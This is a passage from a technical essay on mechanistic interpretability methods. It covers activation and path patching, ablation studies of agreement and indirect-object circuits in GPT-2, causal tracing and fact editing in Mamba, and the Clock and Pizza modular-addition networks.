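A model that prefers the right form by 30 to 1 for both subjects has a total effect of 30 × 30 − 1 = 899. When the verb came directly after the subject, the average effect ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 across different sizes of GPT-2. An attractor phrase between subject and verb lowered the effect, while one or two adverbs raised it, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Larger models didn't have consistently larger effects. Since the measure multiplies two ratios before averaging, a few very confident predictions can dominate the average.

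Finlayson and colleagues measured indirect effects by patching one neuron at a time from the run with the other subject. They count 768 neurons per layer in small GPT-2, the width of the residual stream. In each layer, they averaged the effects of the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest effects. If the verb directly followed the subject, this average kept growing towards the top of the network. If anything came between them, even a single adverb, the average peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They interpret this as two mechanisms for agreement, one for adjacent words and one for separated ones.

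A simpler explanation is that the same mechanism may produce both patterns. Positions in a transformer exchange information only through attention, so a change in the top layer can affect the prediction only if it is at the last position. If the patches were at the subject, their effect would have to fall to zero at the top whenever another word came before the verb. When the verb comes next, the subject is itself the last position, and its top layers feed straight into the output. The results for XLNet fit this explanation. XLNet normally predicts a word from a placeholder rather than from the last word it has read, and Finlayson and colleagues found only one pattern in it, with effects that approach zero at the top in every structure. They attribute this to XLNet's training on many word orders. Patching every position separately, as Kallini and colleagues did, would help decide between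 the explanations.

They also tried intervening on attention heads but got no consistent results. Heads may still play a part, since something has to carry the subject's grammatical number to a later position.

Another problem with patching single neurons is that it combines one value from the plural run with hundreds from the singular run, a combination the model may never produce on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, with enough swaps, some patched points will fall outside almost any region that activations normally occupy, except a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose two activations normally stay within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

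An intervention that moves activations outside their normal range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It can mislead if it triggers a pathway that ordinary text never activates, because that pathway may produce the answer the experimenter expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), which tests ways of detecting such cases, cites evidence that patching estimates also contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

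### Localised units against random ones

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues extended this work to seven newer open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they took half the pairs and ranked every unit in the residual stream by how strongly the size of its activation at the end of the sentence distinguished the two versions. They then zeroed the top-ranked units and tested on the other half of the pairs whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random units.

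| Share of units zeroed | Accuracy lost, localised units (points) | Accuracy lost, random units (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

These figures are averages over all 67 phenomena, not just agreement. At 0.5 per cent, accuracy falls more than five times as much with the localised units as with random ones. At 5 per cent the loss is the largest in the table, but random units cause 84 per cent as much, so most of it probably reflects general damage. From 1 to 5 per cent, accuracy falls a further 7.6 points with ranked units and 11.0 with random ones, so the lower-ranked units seem to have no special importance for grammar.

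GPT2-XL, one of the seven models, has 48 layers of 1,600 units, so zeroing 1 per cent of them removes 768. In the LSTM, zeroing a single unit could reduce performance on agreement across an attractor to chance. The effect of zeroing the top 1 per cent also varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.76. The five models other than Gemma and Mistral lost 3.9 points on average.

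The result also depends on the type of ablation. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced activations with a mean instead of zero, ablating the top 1 per cent of units lowered performance by 7.88 points, and ablating random units lowered it by 5.82. This reduced the difference from 5.9 points to 2.1. They computed one mean over all units in all layers, so for many units that mean may be no more typical than zero.

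The study's main finding is that the sets of units for different kinds of agreement overlap. The top 1 per cent of units for one kind shared, on average, between 15 and 23 per cent of its members with the sets for other kinds, such as "these cars" or "the boys … themselves", compared with 6 to 8 per cent for phenomena that don't involve agreement. The researchers infer that agreement is a real category within the models. The overlap is only a correlation, though, because they didn't test whether removing only the shared units impairs several kinds of agreement at once. They also selected units by their response to an error at the end of a sentence, and such units might respond to the error without having helped to predict the right verb.

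Number may also lie along a direction that spans many units, and removing units one by one is then the wrong experiment. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) finds such a direction for verb agreement in the activations of GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It reflects the hidden state at the last token across the plane perpendicular to this direction, which flips the state's component along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. During free text generation, the procedure intervenes only when the combined probability of "is", "are", "was" and "were" is high enough, and it can switch the verb's number with little effect on other words.

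Any method that learns a direction from examples needs to be tested on new examples. Kumon and Yanaka compared distributed alignment search, which learns such directions, with ordinary patching on sentences made from an entirely separate vocabulary. The results of alignment search fluctuated, while those of patching stayed much the same.

### Path patching

The best-known causal analysis of a transformer concerns indirect objects. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. A model can get this right by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that implement something like this procedure. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name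 in 99.3 per cent of their sentences, with average log-odds of 3.56, or about 35 to 1.

Ordinary patching shows a head's total effect on the output, but not whether that effect is direct or passes through later heads. Path patching separates these routes. In an invented model, head A outputs a, head B reads it and outputs b = 2a, and the log-odds are a + b. On the original sentence a = 1, and on a second sentence a = 0.

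| Run | a as the output receives it | b | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A patched everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A patched on its way to the output only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A patched on its way to B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 3 points that depend on A, 1 goes straight to the output and 2 go through B. In GPT-2, the experimenter chooses a sending head and one or more receivers, such as the queries of later heads, and proceeds as follows:

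1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a counterfactual one, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output from the counterfactual run, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. During this run, record the value that each receiver would have taken.
4. Run the original a last time with the receivers set to the recorded values, let everything after them recompute, and compare the log-odds with those of the unmodified model.

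Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. The MLPs are not held fixed, so a "direct" route here is one that bypasses the other heads but may pass through several MLPs.

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on back towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

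| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
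| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace the name movers if these are removed |

Patching one head at a time wouldn't show what information the heads pass to each other, so Wang and colleagues designed counterfactual sentences to find out. The S-inhibition heads might signal the repeated name or its position. To separate the two, they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences in which only one had changed. Using random names in the same positions lowered the log-odds from 3.55 to 2.45. Keeping the repeated name but swapping the positions of the two names in the first clause lowered them to −0.99, making the wrong name more likely than the right one. The heads therefore transmit both kinds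 of information, but mostly the position where the repeated name first appeared.

The same method can give very different results with different counterfactual sentences. When the researchers patched the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with different names in the same positions, the log-odds hardly changed. When they used sentences with altered positions, the log-odds fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. An experimenter who had used only the first kind of sentence would have concluded that the duplicate-token and induction heads don't matter. For the main search, Wang and colleagues used counterfactuals with three unrelated names, which remove the repetition as well as the original names.

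Knowing the mechanism also let Wang and colleagues predict an error. If the model avoids repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names repeat. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. This test requires only output probabilities, and they concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, given enough effort.

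### Backup heads and what faithfulness leaves out

To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average output over the three-name sentences. The log-odds fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit's faithfulness score, the share of the model's performance it retained, was 87 per cent. The score covers only attention heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs working. In early tests, removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the later MLPs together left the model unable to do the task.

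Wang and colleagues then removed the three name movers from the full model. The log-odds fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads write the answer, because other heads compensated. Some that had contributed little became the main contributors, and one of the negative heads, 10.7, began to contribute positively. The researchers labelled eight of the compensating heads backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers even without the ablation, and the rest are more varied. The researchers suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that disables parts of the network at random, but they didn't test this.

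An ablation therefore measures what happens after the rest of the network has adjusted. Ablation alone would suggest that the name movers are nearly irrelevant, although path patching shows that they account for most of the direct effect on the output in the intact model. The two results are compatible because the model normally uses these heads but can do the task without them. The LSTM's redundant number units posed a simpler version of this problem, whereas in GPT-2 some heads change what they contribute once others are removed.

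Backup heads also reveal a weakness in the faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its log-odds came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's gap of 0.46. The smaller circuit is the better explanation if judged by faithfulness alone, even though it omits heads that they knew to matter. They therefore added a test of completeness, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly the model's whole original score, so the circuit still lacks some important parts.

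*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) used path patching to look for the parts of GPT-2 small that choose "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". A small fraction of the component and token pairs nearly matched the full model's performance on the basic task, but more complex sentences needed substantially more pairs. The size of the agreement circuit therefore depends on which sentences the experimenter tests.

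### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Searching for circuits by hand takes a long time, so researchers have automated it. A program scores each connection between components, averages the scores over a set of sentences, and keeps the connections that score highest. It usually estimates the scores from gradients to avoid running every patch. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the resulting circuits vary in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, including indirect objects and agreement.

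Some of the variation across sentences comes from the model itself. When the researchers computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each sentence, the standard deviation across sentences was often close to half the mean. Gradient estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. The average effect can therefore be far from the effect on most individual sentences.

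They then drew 100 datasets from the original one by sampling its sentences with replacement, and searched for a circuit using each. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Averaged over models and tasks, the index was 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts gave 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is at least 0.8 under resampling.

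The circuits also depended on the counterfactual. When one experiment created it by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuits changed with the amount of noise. The effect of changing the scoring method varied by task. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on indirect objects, the circuits had only 3 to 12 connections, and their overlap with the most typical circuit fell as low as 0.071. On agreement, the overlap never dropped below 0.53. But even a fairly stable circuit can be a poor account of the model, since the agreement circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the inputs.

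These figures don't carry over directly to the 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tested automatic searches based on gradient estimates, while Wang and colleagues ran the actual patches. Wang and colleagues also checked several classes of head in other ways, for instance by confirming that the name movers copy names in general. But the variation between sentences applies to both gradient estimates and actual patches, because Méloux and colleagues found it in the same model when they measured effects exactly.

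## Factual recall in Mamba, a modern recurrent network

Mamba is a recurrent network that performs about as well as transformers of similar size. Like an LSTM, it carries a fixed-size state from token to token, but like a transformer, it also has a residual stream with a vector for every token at every layer. Researchers can therefore try experiments designed for transformers on a recurrent model. They have done this most thoroughly for factual recall, such as completing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

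### The state update

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, built the model from state space layers. Each layer has many channels. At token t, a channel receives one number xₜ and updates a small state vector hₜ:

- Step size: Δₜ = softplus(w · uₜ + b), where softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)
- Share of the old state kept: Āₜ = exp(−αΔₜ)
- Write strength: B̄ₜ = Bₜ(1 − Āₜ)/α
- New state: hₜ = Āₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ
- Output: yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + Dxₜ

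Here uₜ is the vector of all the layer's channels at token t, and Bₜ and Cₜ are linear functions of it. The weights are w, b, D and the positive numbers α. In earlier state space models, Δ, B and C were the same at every token, so whether the network stored a token couldn't depend on its content. Gu and Dao made all three depend on the token.

Āₜ lies between 0 and 1 and acts like the forget gate of an LSTM, while B̄ₜ acts like the input gate. Unlike in an LSTM, one number, Δₜ, controls both. If α is 1, a step of Δₜ = 3 keeps 0.05 of the old state and writes the new input with strength 0.95Bₜ. A step of 0.02 keeps 0.98 and writes with strength 0.02Bₜ. These are the same gate values as in the worked example of an LSTM unit storing "boy". With α at 1, the share of the old state replaced, 1 − Āₜ, is exactly σ(w · uₜ + b), the form of an LSTM gate.

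Mamba's gates depend only on the layer's input at the current token, whereas an LSTM's also depend on the layer's previous output. Changing a Mamba layer's state therefore can't affect that layer's later gates. If an experimenter adds a vector d to the state at one token, the state three tokens later differs by d multiplied by the values of Ā at those three tokens. In an LSTM, the same change would spread through the gates to other units.

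The second generation, Mamba-2, groups channels into heads, with one step size per head. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes its update as weighting the old state by a single decay factor between 0 and 1. Despite its name, Mamba-2.8b is a first-generation model with 2.8 billion parameters.

### A grid and a hidden state

Mamba has no attention heads or MLPs. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, label the activations inside a layer as follows:

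- a: a linear projection of the residual stream
- c: the result of a convolution, which mixes a at the current token with a at the three tokens before it, followed by a nonlinear function called SiLU
- s: the output of the state space update, which takes c as its input
- g: a gate that the layer computes from the current token's residual stream alone
- o = W_o(s ⊙ g): the layer's output, which it adds to the residual stream

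The residual stream and these five activations exist at every layer and position, so they form a grid like a transformer's. Each Mamba layer processes all the prompt's tokens in one call, and a hook on the layer can change its output at any position.

The state h is harder to reach. Gu and Dao made their code fast by keeping the state in the GPU's quickest memory and never writing it out in full, so an ordinary hook cannot read or overwrite it. Experimenters have to substitute slower code, such as the MambaLens library, which has a hook for the state at each position. Substitute code can also need far more memory. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, rewrote the computation for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, and their version needed 42.9 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, too much for their 24 GB card.

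That model has 80 heads per layer, each with 64 channels of 128 state numbers. This makes 655,360 state numbers per layer. To transfer everything it has stored from one text into its run on another, as with the LSTM's 2,600 numbers, an experimenter would have to copy the states of all layers and the recent inputs that each convolution still needs.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2

The transformer experiment comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

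1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but sets one activation to its clean value.

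This is activation patching with the corrupted run as the base. The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle", and an activation's indirect effect is how much restoring that activation raises the probability.

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at one position after one layer could recover much of this. Near the top of the network, this worked at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that position. The new finding was a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Restoring layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points, almost half the total. The MLPs' outputs at this site had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

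Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream at the last subject token while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention at its corrupted outputs instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs take in the subject's name and add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt.

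### The same experiment on Mamba

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. They used 400 facts from six relations, including athletes' sports, countries' capitals and companies' headquarters. They corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject instead of adding noise. The clean prompt might be "Michael Jordan professionally played", and the corrupted one "Pelé professionally played".

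Sharma and colleagues made this change because noise can produce activations that no ordinary text would. The change also narrows what the experiment measures. Noise can hide that the subject is an athlete, but Jordan and Pelé are both athletes, so patching between them can reveal only what distinguishes their sports. They also divided each indirect effect by the total effect, so a score of 1 means the patch fully restored the probability of the right answer.

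Mamba had the same two sites. Patching the residual stream had a strong effect at the last subject token in the early and middle layers. Patching at the last token of the prompt had almost no effect up to layer 46 of 64, after which the score jumped to 1. This change was sharper than in Pythia.

Mamba's components didn't match a transformer's as well. To get visible effects, Sharma and colleagues patched each component across a window of ten layers. The state space output s mattered only at the late site, like attention in a transformer. But no component behaved like a transformer's MLPs, which have a strong effect at the early site and none at the late one. The gate g came closest, but its effect was very weak.

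They next used Meng and colleagues' severing test, restoring the residual stream while holding s, g or o at its corrupted values. At the early site, holding o did the most damage, and they infer that W_o is important for recall. However, o contains everything that s and g contribute, so holding it should do at least about as much damage as holding either one.

They also subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the effect of o and found that a large effect remained at the early site. This subtraction doesn't isolate the effect of W_o either, because the layer multiplies s by g. Suppose both are 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run. Patching either alone raises the product from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, while patching both raises it to 9, a gain of 8. Subtracting the two separate gains leaves 4, which comes entirely from the interaction between s and g.

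Sharma and colleagues also gathered evidence by editing the weights. They used ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a vector of facts when it receives a vector for a subject. ROME finds an output vector that would make the model give a chosen false answer, then changes the matrix slightly so that it returns this vector for that subject. Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 facts. An edit scored well if it changed the answer, worked on paraphrases and did not change answers about similar subjects.

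Edits to any of Mamba's three main projection matrices scored well over a range of early and middle layers, and W_o gave the best results. So a fact can be inserted in many places, and a successful edit doesn't show that the model originally stored the fact there. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work on transformers, which found that the sites patching identified were not always the best ones to edit.

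### Why attention blocking doesn't carry over

Mamba has no attention scores to set to minus infinity, but the state update is linear, so we can calculate how much an earlier token k contributes to the output at a later token q through c at k:

C_q · (Āₖ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ Ā_q ⊙ B̄ₖ)xₖ

Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting this amount, but the model could often still use information from token k. The convolution had already mixed token k into c at the next three tokens, which passed it on. Subtracting those contributions too is difficult because SiLU is nonlinear, which leaves no single correct way to divide its output among the tokens. For example, SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76. If two tokens each add 1 before the SiLU, removing one lowers the result by 1.03, although that token alone would have produced only 0.73.

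Instead, they replaced *a* at token *k* with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, again in windows of ten layers. This stops those layers from passing information about token *k* to any later token, whereas attention blocking can stop it from reaching just one. On 700 facts, ablating the words outside the subject, which specify the relation, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 50 per cent in the early-middle layers. Ablating the subject did the most damage in the early layers and in layers 43 to 48. The later range is about where the effect of patching moves from the subject to the end of the prompt.

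This resembles the flow of information in transformers, but Sharma and colleagues say they can't make strong claims about the last token's role, because the ablation also changes all the tokens in between. Path patching could get closer to cutting a single route. The experimenter would recompute the layer using a replacement value for a at token k, then copy only the resulting s at token q into the original run. This would take more computation, and the result would still depend on the replacement value.

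### Indirect objects in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters on the indirect-object task previously used with GPT-2. They considered the two-name version too easy, so they used three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, and the next sentence breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is "Lucas". The model answered correctly on about 96 per cent of the task's prompts.

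Patching the input to one layer at a time had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39, and zeroing a layer's output did the most harm at the same two. To find out which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first replaced the input to every layer's convolution with activations from a prompt with a different answer. The layers could still process each token but could not pass on what distinguished the original prompt. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was absent from 82 per cent of the final sets of restored layers, so it seems to matter mainly for how it processes each token separately.

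Patching the parts of layer 39's convolution separately showed that it moves each name one token forward before the state space update. An experimenter who patched the input to the update at the name itself would therefore probably see little effect and might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't use names. Consistent with this shift, patching the state directly showed that it carried the relevant information from the token after the name until the last token of the prompt.

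Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also averaged the input to layer 39's state update at the token after each name, separately for each name position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they were much less compatible with those from the second sentence, where names appear for a second time. Some earlier layer must therefore mark a name as repeated. The researchers didn't establish which one, so their account is less complete than that of the 26-head circuit in GPT-2.

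### Steering through a bottleneck

Interventions can also improve a model's performance. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for places where Mamba passes too much information through too few activations. In a model with 130 million parameters, a measure of the diversity of information in each layer was highest at layer 20 of 24.

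Within that layer, they computed what they call activation subspaces from a sum of the states at all tokens, weighted by each token's estimated influence. There are 768, which is also the width of the model's residual stream, so each "subspace" appears to be a single coordinate. They kept the 668 whose values varied most and zeroed each in turn. For 435 of them, this lowered accuracy by at least 2 per cent, and for another 155 it made little difference. In later runs, they multiplied the first group by five and the second by two.

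They report that this improved performance by an average of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, with settings tuned only on general text. Their control experiment on IFEval, a test of following instructions, showed no gain. The unmodified model scored 72.5 per cent, and steering the chosen subspaces in layer 20 left the score unchanged. Steering other layers lowered it to between 59 and 69 per cent, and steering random subspaces in layer 20 lowered it to 67 per cent. Elsewhere, however, they report that IFEval improved the most.

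Even a reliable gain wouldn't prove that layer 20 had been limiting the model, since multiplying activations by five may improve the output for some other reason. Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned Mamba, which did better on long texts. They made seven changes at once and didn't test them separately, so its success can't confirm that layer 20 was limiting the original model.

### Two sets of heads that pass the same test

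Jiang and Zhang asked whether the heads that an experiment picks out are the only ones that would pass its test. They studied what they call the state sink, the tendency of Mamba's step size Δ to be unusually large at boundary tokens, such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. They selected Mamba-2 heads in two ways:

- Set A contains the heads whose Δ rises at the start marker but not at newlines or the other kinds of token they checked.
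- Set B contains the same number of heads, chosen for having the highest activation.

In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, each set has 254 of the 5,120 heads, and only 13 heads are in both. Jiang and Zhang removed the output of each set and measured how much the loss rose on the first eight tokens after the start marker and on predictions of newlines. They subtracted the average rise for 30 random sets of the same size. The loss is in nats, and each extra nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7.

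A large effect from both sets could have come entirely from the few heads they share. Jiang and Zhang therefore also removed the shared heads alone, and each set without them:

| Model and test | All of A | All of B | Shared heads only | A without shared | B without shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
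| 2.7B, after start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets do more damage than random heads in every row, so either could be mistaken for the circuit. Without the shared heads, the last row is the only one where both sets still do more damage than random heads. In the smaller model, the remainder of A does less. But in every row, the shared heads and at least one of the remainders each do more damage than random heads, even though they have no heads in common. Jiang and Zhang registered their main predictions in advance but added this comparison while revising the paper.

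Separate sets can each pass because ablation tests whether removing a set makes the model fail, and this may be true of many sets. Suppose a prediction depends on p × q, where p and q are the outputs of two heads and both equal 1. Removing either head reduces the product to zero, so each head passes the test perfectly, but neither is the whole mechanism. Comparing them with random heads doesn't help, because it shows only that each matters more than a typical head.

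Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the signal used to select set A, Δ's response to boundary tokens, explains the heads' effect. In Mamba-2, removing the part of Δ that depends on the text changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while removing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads' effect therefore apparently doesn't come from Δ's response to boundary tokens. Removing set A also made the 2.7-billion-parameter model fail all 30 trials of finding a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens. The model had passed all 30 with set A intact, and it still passed them all when an equal number of other highly active heads were removed.

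They suggest re-examining earlier results based on a single probe, including those of Sharma and colleagues. The criticism doesn't fit that study well, because Sharma and colleagues located their sites by patching and used a first-generation model whose channels don't share Δ. Their sites may still not be unique, and their successful edits in many layers show that more than one place can control the answer.

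### What transfers and what can be compared

| Experiment | In a transformer | In Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream | One layer and position | The same |
| Editing a fact in the weights | An MLP's output matrix | The same procedure, but on a different matrix |
| Patching components | Attention heads and MLPs | Convolution, state space output and gate |
| Blocking information from one token | Remove one attention link | Replace the token's input with an average, which affects all later tokens |
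| Changing the memory of earlier tokens | Cached keys and values | Each layer's state and recent convolution inputs |

Even when two studies use the same intervention, their numbers may not be comparable. Meng and colleagues' 8.7 points and Sharma and colleagues' score of 1 use different scales, corruptions and facts, so they don't show that recall is more localised in Mamba. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of Mamba with Pythia is sounder, because they ran both models on the same facts with the same measure. Similarly, the indirect-object results don't show which model's mechanism is simpler, because Wang and colleagues counted attention heads on a two-name task and found 26, while Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for important layers on a three-name task and found a single dominant one.

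Jiang and Zhang apply an intervention they call "delta_zero" to both Mamba and Mamba-2, but it works differently in each. In Mamba, it sets the whole step size to zero, so Āₜ becomes 1, B̄ₜ becomes 0 and the channel's state stops changing. In Mamba-2, it leaves the learned constant b in place, so the head keeps updating its state at a fixed rate. The intervention raised the loss after the start marker by 1.71 nats in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and by 0.03 in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, but much of that gap could come from the difference in the intervention.

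## Addition: the same answers from different computations

Researchers got most of the results so far by changing activations in models they could run themselves. Addition is a good test of whether someone could learn the same things only by sending enough well-chosen prompts, because we know the right answer to every sum and several quite different computations produce it.

### Two programs that no input can tell apart

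Take two programs that add two numbers. The first computes h = x₁ + x₂ and outputs y = h. The second sets h = x₁ and outputs y = h + x₂. On the inputs 2 and 3, they respond as follows:

| Intervention | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Set h to 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Patch h from a run on 4 and 1 | 5 | 7 |

The patch makes no difference in the first program because 4 and 1 also add up to 5. In the second program, h becomes 4 and the output is 4 + 3 = 7. Either intervention immediately distinguishes the programs, which no choice of inputs can do.

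The general argument goes like this:

1. With black-box access, all the evidence consists of inputs and the outputs they produced.
2. Two networks that compute the same function give the same output for every input, so they yield the same evidence however many prompts the experimenter sends.
3. A claim about what an internal part does is a claim about how the output would change if someone intervened on that part.
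4. Some networks compute the same function but respond differently to such interventions.
5. So if the network could be any one of these, black-box evidence alone can't establish the claim.

The toy programs prove the fourth premise, and the conclusion follows. The conclusion doesn't affect claims about how changing the prompt changes the output, which black-box experiments can still establish. The argument is weakest at the "if" in its last line, because an experimenter might have other grounds for ruling out the alternatives, for instance if training always led to the same computation.

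### Clock and Pizza

Training on the same task doesn't always produce the same computation. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers that add modulo 59. The right answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions.

The two networks they studied most closely both place the numbers on circles. On one such circle, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number. The first network has ordinary attention and adds the angles of the two numbers. It can do this by multiplying coordinates, since cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and a similar formula gives the sine. Its score for a candidate answer c is then:

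Clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

In the second network, the researchers fixed the attention weights at a constant. It averages the two points instead, which gives the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. This method needs absolute values instead of products, and ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, compute absolute values easily. The score is:

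Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, which makes the answer harder to read off. With k = 1, for example, 10 + 12 and 55 + 26 both give 22 modulo 59. The Clock score for 22 is 1 for both sums, but the Pizza score is 0.99 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The trained network compensates by combining circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the answers right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

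Both complete networks answer all 3,481 questions correctly, so someone who saw only their answers could not tell which network was which.

The researchers distinguished the Pizza and Clock networks with two measures. The first compares the gradients of a score with respect to the two input vectors, which were 99.4 per cent similar in the Pizza network and 33.4 per cent similar in the Clock network. The second measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for Pizza and 0.85 for Clock.

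The second measure needs only the output scores. An interface that returned log-probabilities for enough candidate answers would also reveal the pattern. The log-odds between two answers are the difference between their scores, and the extra factor multiplies both scores, so it multiplies their difference too. Log-probabilities can therefore separate these two hypotheses when the answers alone can't, but they can't identify the computation in general. For example, we could build a network that adds angles like the Clock and then multiplies every score by the Pizza factor, and its scores would match Pizza's exactly. Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit.

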